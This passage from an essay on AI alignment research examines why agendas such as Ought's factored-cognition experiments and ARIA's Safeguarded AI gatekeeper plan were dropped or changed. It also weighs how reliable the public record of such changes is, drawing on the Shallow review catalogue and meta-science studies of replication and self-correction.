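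Ought's staff explained the move from experiments to a product in August 2022, in answers to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had found choosing a suitable task about as hard as designing the method. If an experiment on film reviews or exam questions failed, they couldn't tell whether the problem was factored cognition or the task they had chosen. The findings seemed to depend so heavily on the task that the researchers doubted they would hold in real use. A product with users would give them a reason to study one task rather than another.

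Ought's product, Elicit, first helped people make forecasts. Ought then decided that forecasters were held back more by the difficulty of doing good research than by a lack of forecasting software, so it turned Elicit into a research assistant. Ought's *Elicit* reports that around 30% of the researchers who signed up said they most needed help reviewing literature, so Ought built that first.

Ought still regarded its work on Elicit as alignment research. Elicit searched for papers, summarised them and extracted details in separate steps so that people could check each one. Ought preferred this to training one large system only on its final answers, and its staff hoped to show that such a system could compete with less transparent ones. They also saw that improving the product could conflict with doing alignment research, because the features users wanted might teach them nothing about alignment,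 and the best improvement might sometimes be to use a larger model. They expected such choices to be harder if Ought were a for-profit company.

In September 2023 Elicit became an independent public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and announced $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users. Ought (2023) said that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit and that most of its staff had moved there. Ought's board, which included Christiano, wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow, and also thought a stake in the company was a good investment for Ought. Ought expected to do very little for several years, but might resume its activities if Elicit made enough money for its investors.

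Funding explains why most of Ought's staff moved to a company in 2023, but not why they had ended their experiments almost four years earlier, when donors were still willing to support them. Between those events, their product increasingly influenced what they studied, but they had built it partly because their own results were so hard to interpret.

### A funder that changed its own plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's funder of ambitious research, went further and withdrew money from part of its own agenda. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper". For instance, an AI system would propose a plan for running a power grid and a mathematical proof that the plan met certain safety requirements, and the gatekeeper would check the proof. Some teams would build the mathematical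 tools, one or more would develop AI systems that could use them, and others would apply the results.

In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA stopped selecting teams for the main phase of the work on AI systems. The programme's director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, each leading model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation organisation METR had shown the same pattern. He now expected AI companies to soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose no applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

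ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason for the wider change of plan. She said governments had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

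ARIA had intended to fund a second round of projects on physical systems, partly to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot. *Safeguarded AI*, its page about the programme, explains that events had disproved ARIA's assumption that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. ARIA cancelled the second round and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

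ARIA changed its forecast of AI progress, and as a result the teams preparing to apply for the £18 million lost their chance at it, whatever the merits of their proposals. The money stayed in the programme, so ARIA wasn't trying to cut spending, and it didn't credit an outside critic with any of this.

In 2026 ARIA invited new proposals, due by 1 July, to build and verify security-critical software or to try to break it. This gave researchers in formal verification a financial reason to propose work on cybersecurity. Some may have planned to do it anyway, so a list of successful applicants wouldn't show which had changed their plans to suit the funder.

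## How complete and how reliable is the record?

Nobody keeps a register of the research agendas that people drop, or of their reasons. The nearest thing is the "Shallow review of technical AI safety", a catalogue of current work published yearly since 2023. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, published the third edition in December 2025 and says it also tracks things that didn't work out. Changes in an organisation's funding are easier to check, because funders such as Open Philanthropy publish the dates and amounts of their grants.

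### How the reviewers work

The catalogue's reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and that they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Two hours on each of around 70 agendas comes to roughly 140 hours for the whole field. In 2016, one Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone.

For the 2025 edition, the reviewers went through a year of Alignment Forum posts, papers with phrases such as "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. They used a language model to filter and sort more than 3,000 links, found that it systematically left things out, and then checked the links by hand. They also asked 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

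Some mistakes still got through. AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, complained that its entry gave invented titles for three of its publications and listed a critique that didn't exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address.

The finished review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search. An increase in the number of critiques they list could have the same cause.

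The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists critiques for just over 30 entries and says "not found" or "none found" for 21 others. Some of the listed critiques aren't technical. The entry for the Center for AI Safety, for example, notes only that various people hated SB 1047, a Californian AI bill the center had supported. The review's critiques come from a search for pages that link to or cite each piece of work, and it mostly leaves out criticism on social media. *Methodology*, which describes how the review was made, says that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that the review's coverage of the ones that exist is probably very incomplete.

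Readers disputed other items. One pointed out that a comment by Nate Soares, listed as a critique of a plan for provably safe AI, was his attempt to summarise the plan. Another reported that a critique of QACI, a proposal to give an AI system a fully mathematical goal, had apparently been deleted by its author. The QACI entry now says "none found", which would lead a historian relying on it to conclude that nobody had objected.

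The low count is therefore weak evidence that researchers rarely criticise one another's agendas. It is equally consistent with researchers objecting in conversation, in comments on drafts and in posts that later disappear.

### Can the lists show which agendas ended?

The 2024 edition has a "Graveyard" for work the reviewers knew to be inactive. It gives no reasons for any of its five main headings. One is the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed that year. Another, "Old-school OpenAI", is mostly a list of people who had left the company. A third is David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, although the same edition lists a Krueger laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active.

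The two remaining headings that look like research agendas are MIRI's agent foundations and a group's experiments on how language models interact. MIRI published its reasons for changing its priorities. The reviewers noted that some former MIRI researchers had continued to work on alignment elsewhere, so the end of this work at MIRI was partly a move to other employers.

A larger count that treated every entry dropped between successive editions as an abandoned agenda would be wrong in several ways, as the table shows.

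| What a reader of the lists would see | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts was in the 2023 edition but missing from the 2024 edition at first | He was still doing it, and the reviewers restored the entry after a comment |
| Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight" had no public output in 2024 | A closely related idea, monitoring a model's written reasoning, had 17 outputs in the 2025 edition under another name |
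| The name of OpenAI's Superalignment team was in the Graveyard | A reader thought the whole team had gone, while a reviewer thought its agenda continued elsewhere |
| Shard theory, which Turner took up after impact measures, was still listed in 2024 | The reviewers described it as "now more of an empirical ML agenda" |

The 2025 reviewers also reorganised the whole catalogue, splitting some agendas, merging others, and grouping work more by type of solution and less by its leading researchers. A count of missing entries would mostly measure these editorial decisions, so there is no reliable figure for how many agendas ended or what share of them have a published explanation.

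The lists are also poor at showing the changes that matter most here. The first edition appeared after Turner had left impact measures and ARC had turned to heuristic arguments. DeepMind pulled back from sparse autoencoders during the period covered by the 2025 edition, but that edition lists 44 outputs for work of this kind, more than for any other entry except red-teaming. A reader could easily take it for one of the healthiest agendas in the field. Each entry covers many groups, so the total can stay much the same when one influential team leaves.

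The reviewers could collect better evidence with little extra work. When they classify an agenda as inactive or as having no recent output, they usually contact the people involved to check that they haven't missed anything. If they also asked why the work had stopped, and published the answers with dates, the catalogue would record the reasons soon after the decisions to stop were made.

### Which way do the gaps distort the picture?

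A researcher who loses interest in a project usually has no reason to announce it. But if someone has criticised the project publicly, readers may expect a reply, and a later change of direction will look like a concession unless the researcher explains it. Agendas that ended after a public dispute are therefore easier to find than those that ended quietly, which makes outside critique look more influential than it was.

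People who write public retrospectives probably differ from their colleagues. Someone comfortable admitting a mistake in public may also be more willing to listen to critics and to thank them. If so, retrospectives overstate how often critics persuade people. Researchers with less secure jobs, or with a funder to reassure, may have changed their minds for the same reasons without leaving any record.

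The published record understates outside influence overall because it omits private criticism. Alignment researchers often send drafts to colleagues, and an objection at that stage can end a project before outsiders know it exists. Neither the project nor the critique then appears in the record. Credit can also go to the wrong person. If a colleague raises an objection in private and a stranger later posts the same one, only the stranger's contribution is visible.

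An invented example shows how large these effects could be. Suppose that 20 agendas end, and that outside critique contributed to 8 of those endings. The researchers publicly explain 6 of those 8, but only 3 of the other 12. Someone who reads all 9 explanations will find that critics mattered in 6, or 67%, although the true share is 40%. Now suppose that in 2 of the 6, the critics spoke privately and the researchers didn't mention them. The reader will then credit critics in 4 of the 9, or 44%, which is close to the true share only because the two errors offset each other.

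Memory also makes the record less reliable. People reconstruct their reasons in light of what they believe now, and may sincerely remember a gradual loss of enthusiasm as a response to one argument. Later events can make them forget a critic's influence, as the rise of language models may have done in Turner's 2024 account. Generosity can make them overstate it. DeepMind's team thanked a long list of people nine months after its decision on sparse autoencoders, when those people's views had come to look right, and may have remembered their influence as larger than it was.

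Critics' accounts are selective too. Someone who correctly predicted that an agenda would fail has good reason to remind people, and much less reason to mention a similar prediction about an agenda that succeeded. Nobody has collected the failed predictions. This bias mainly makes critics seem more perceptive than they were, but it also exaggerates their influence, because people easily assume that a correct warning was heeded.

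These biases don't all distort the record in the same direction, and no one knows how large they are. Private comments are probably the largest gap, because so many people in the field know one another. The published record therefore probably understates the influence of friends and colleagues just outside an agenda and overstates the influence of public critiques that happen to come before a change.

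### What happens after a finding fails elsewhere?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems, as they have in other sciences, by measuring what a field does without asking anyone for reasons. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) tracks four prominent psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. One was the claim that people find cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which makes the face form something like a smile.

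After the replications, favourable citations of the original studies fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most later papers that cited an original study didn't cite its replication. Of those that cited both and still treated the original favourably, only about half defended it.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compares citations of papers whose findings three large projects had tried to replicate in psychology, economics and the social sciences. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and the gap didn't change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

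These results may understate how much outside critique affects alignment agendas. Most people who cite a psychology paper have no stake in it and may never hear about the replication. In alignment, the important readers are the few people who run an agenda, and they are much less likely to miss an objection, which often appears directly beneath their own post. Citations also measure belief across a whole literature, whereas an agenda changes when a particular team decides to spend its time differently. DeepMind's team could step back from sparse autoencoders while dozens of papers about them continued to appear, and a citation count would not have shown the change.

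Another difference is that a replication tests whether a specific result is true, whereas most critiques of alignment agendas concern whether a line of work will one day be useful. A researcher can reasonably carry on despite a strong objection of this second kind. The citation studies therefore apply best to narrow experimental claims, such as a method's score on a benchmark. They are a poor guide to how researchers respond to arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

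### Do scientists admit that they have changed their minds?

Rohrer and colleagues (2021) asked psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and published 13 statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. The project accepted a statement only if the loss of confidence came mainly from a problem with the theory or methods, and if the author took responsibility for that problem. Researchers who had simply accepted someone else's failed replication didn't qualify, so the project can't show how often outsiders prompt a change of mind.

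A separate survey of 316 scientists from various disciplines is more informative about the missing cases. About 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but these doubts rarely became part of the public record. Participation was voluntary, and those with doubts may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Still, the contrast between 13 public statements and well over a hundred private admissions suggests that scientists usually don't disclose such doubts publicly.

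The comparison with psychology carries over most directly, because researchers in both fields have much the same reasons for silence. Admitting an error takes time and may harm a career, and nobody requires it. Alignment researchers can publish a change of mind more easily, since a forum post needs no editor and readers on LessWrong often praise people who write one. The share of changes that leave a public trace is therefore probably higher than in psychology. But the survey covered single findings, and giving up an agenda can affect colleagues' jobs and a funder's plans, which gives people more reason to keep quiet.

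### Do outsiders wait for the leader to go?

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading researcher died early. They compared the areas of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. An early death has little to do with the state of a subject, whereas researchers who choose to leave one may do so because it is already in decline.

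After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the area. People who had never worked with the scientist published over 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that leader was alive.

If alignment researchers are similarly reluctant to criticise, some of their doubts are missing from the written record, particularly doubts about agendas with a famous founder. Dan Hendrycks's complaint about "genius worship" in interpretability suggests such a reluctance. The critics who reviewed Redwood and Conjecture stayed anonymous, which is more direct evidence that some people are afraid to criticise openly.

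The comparison with the life sciences is otherwise loose. The life scientists worked in areas with many laboratories, where newcomers could take over a subject, but some alignment agendas have fewer than ten people working on them and may stop when their founder leaves. A founder can also return, as Christiano did, and his colleagues at ARC continued his research while he was away. One case can't show whether his absence made outsiders bolder, and the field has had too few such departures for anyone to repeat the study.
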